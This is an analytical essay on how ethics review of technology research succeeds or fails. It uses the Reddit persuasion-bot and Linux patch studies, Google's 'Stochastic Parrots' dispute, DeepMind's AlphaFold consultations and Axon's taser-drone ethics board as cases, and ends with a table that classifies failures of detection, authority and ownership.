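A company that tests its staff with fake scam emails gets permission from a manager who keeps the test secret. Wu and Lu could similarly have asked one or two senior kernel developers for permission without warning the maintainers who would receive the patches. Doing so would have applied Hurst's advice about moderators to software, and a team can follow that advice without an IRB or a conference.

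### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In October 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and her co-authors submitted a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" to a conference on fairness in computing. It warned about the energy use of large language models and the prejudices they absorb from text on the web. Google requires staff to get internal approval before they submit research, and a manager had approved this paper. In November senior managers nevertheless told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names.

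Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, defended the decision in a message to staff that he later made public. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru told colleagues that she had received the objections through a confidential document, which a manager could read to her without saying who had written it. She asked for the names and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

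Dean's criticisms of the paper may have been fair, but authors normally fix gaps in their references by revising, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said Google's reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. If so, the managers enforced an ordinary rule unusually strictly against a paper that criticised a technology central to Google's business.

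Here the authors had raised the risk themselves, and it came from models that Google and other companies were already building. The reviewers had the power that Zurich's committee lacked, at least over the use of Google's name, but not that committee's independence. They worked for the company, and the authors could neither question them nor appeal to anyone outside. An IRB, by contrast, must let a researcher respond to a refusal.

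The paper still appeared in March 2021, because two of its authors worked at the University of Washington and did not need Google's permission. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had apologised to staff in December for the doubts that Gebru's departure had caused. In February the company fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. Google also promised staff a clearer process for reviewing research, but none of this gave the reviewers more independence.

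### DeepMind's consultation on AlphaFold

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Biologists previously had to work out these shapes through slow laboratory experiments. Knowing a protein's shape helps people design drugs, and could conceivably help someone design a toxin. Before releasing AlphaFold in July 2021, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, security and ethics. It then published the code and, with a European research institute, put hundreds of thousands of predicted structures online for free.

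In a 2022 account of the AlphaFold release, DeepMind presented this as an example of its principles at work. It seems to have gone well. The system already existed, but the company looked for risks while it could still change the release. The experts could not have stopped the release, but DeepMind made the decision in its own name and did not present their advice as permission. No one is known to have used AlphaFold to cause serious harm.

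It is much less clear that the consultation made a difference. DeepMind wrote the account itself, and nobody outside the company can compare the release plan before and after the experts spoke. Competition also favoured openness. A month before the release, academics led by David Baker at the University of Washington had described RoseTTAFold, a similar system that they were making freely available, so a restrictive release would have sent biologists to a rival.

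AlphaFold 3, the next major version, is a similar case. DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts before launching it in May 2024. This time the company offered access only through a website with limits on use, and many scientists complained that they could not check the published results without the code. DeepMind released the code that November and gave academics access to the trained model on request. The limits may have reflected advice about misuse, but they also protected Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses the technology to develop drugs. Both times, DeepMind had commercial reasons for the release it chose. A better test of the advice would be a case where the experts recommended something that cost the company money.

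### Axon's taser drones

Axon sells Tasers (electric stun weapons) and body cameras to police forces. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts to advise on its products. The board had an early success in 2019, when it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras and Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. Its members knew the company might go ahead anyway, so they also described the safeguards a responsible trial would need. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to place drones in schools and other buildings to stop mass shootings, with cameras streaming to the police.

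Nine members resigned in early June. In a joint statement, they said they had pleaded with Axon to hold back and that its plan would spread surveillance with no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, replied that he had meant to start a public discussion about a possible solution. He regretted that the members had left before the company could address their questions. He also announced that Axon was pausing the project.

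The board had clearly warned of the risk, and Axon overrode its advice without claiming that review had settled the matter. The resignations had more influence than the board's vote, although public criticism already under way probably contributed to the pause. Members can use resignation this way only once, and Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council that year. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that recognise faces, a feature the first board had advised against.

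This case is weaker evidence about research because it concerns a product. A company expects to earn money from a drone and may treat outside advice as one business consideration among many. Academic researchers usually have less money at stake, but the Zurich team also overrode advice it had asked for.

### What a handful of cases can show

The Zurich case shows that a review can identify risks without anyone acting on them. The committee recognised the main problems seven months early, but the experiment went ahead unchanged in those respects. In Minnesota, a ruling about a board's jurisdiction was treated as an answer to a question about ethics.

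These cases cannot show how often review works or fails, because failures become public and quiet successes do not. If a committee persuades a team to ask the moderators first, the team runs an ordinary study or none at all, and no journalist writes about it. The Zurich application covered four studies, and only one made the news. The same few scandals are consistent with review failing in one project in 100 or one in 10,000. The successes that do become public are biased the other way, because organisations choose which ones to describe.

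The cases also cannot settle whether review makes researchers less careful. The Zurich researchers used the committee as a defence after people objected, but they also said the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They might have run the same experiment without a committee. Wu and Lu formed their view of the ethics before any board was involved. In both cases, review gave the researchers an excuse afterwards, but there is no sign that expecting it had lowered their standards.

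Hindsight is also a problem, because readers who know that the bots posed as rape survivors will find the committee's warning obvious and its advice weak. The committee's members had an application that described the study as one of four, and Hurst acknowledged that she was judging with knowledge they did not have.

### Detection, authority and ownership

The failed reviews went wrong in different ways. In a failure of detection, reviewers do not recognise the risk in time. In a failure of authority, they recognise it but cannot stop the work, or those who can stop it answer to someone with an interest in the result. In a failure of ownership, each party treats the risk as someone else's responsibility.

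These cases also needed different remedies. Better training would have done little for Zurich's committee, which had already given good advice but lacked the power to make it binding. That power would not have helped Minnesota's IRB, which decided that the study was not its concern, and giving Google's reviewers more power would have made things worse.

| Case | Detection | Authority | Ownership |
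|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit experiment | Partial failure: the committee saw the consent problem but probably not the false identities | Failure: its advice did not bind | Failure: the researchers and the university each pointed to the other |
| Linux patches | Failure: nobody asked the IRB beforehand, and it later saw no human subjects | Not tested | Failure: the team cited the IRB's letter when people objected |
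| "Stochastic Parrots" paper | No failure: the authors raised the risks themselves | Failure: the reviewers had power but no independence | No failure: the authors stood by their concerns |
| AlphaFold release | No known failure | Not tested: no known conflict between the advice and the company's plans | No known failure |
| Axon drones (product) | No failure: the board objected in time | Failure: the company overrode the vote | No failure: the company made the decision in its own name |
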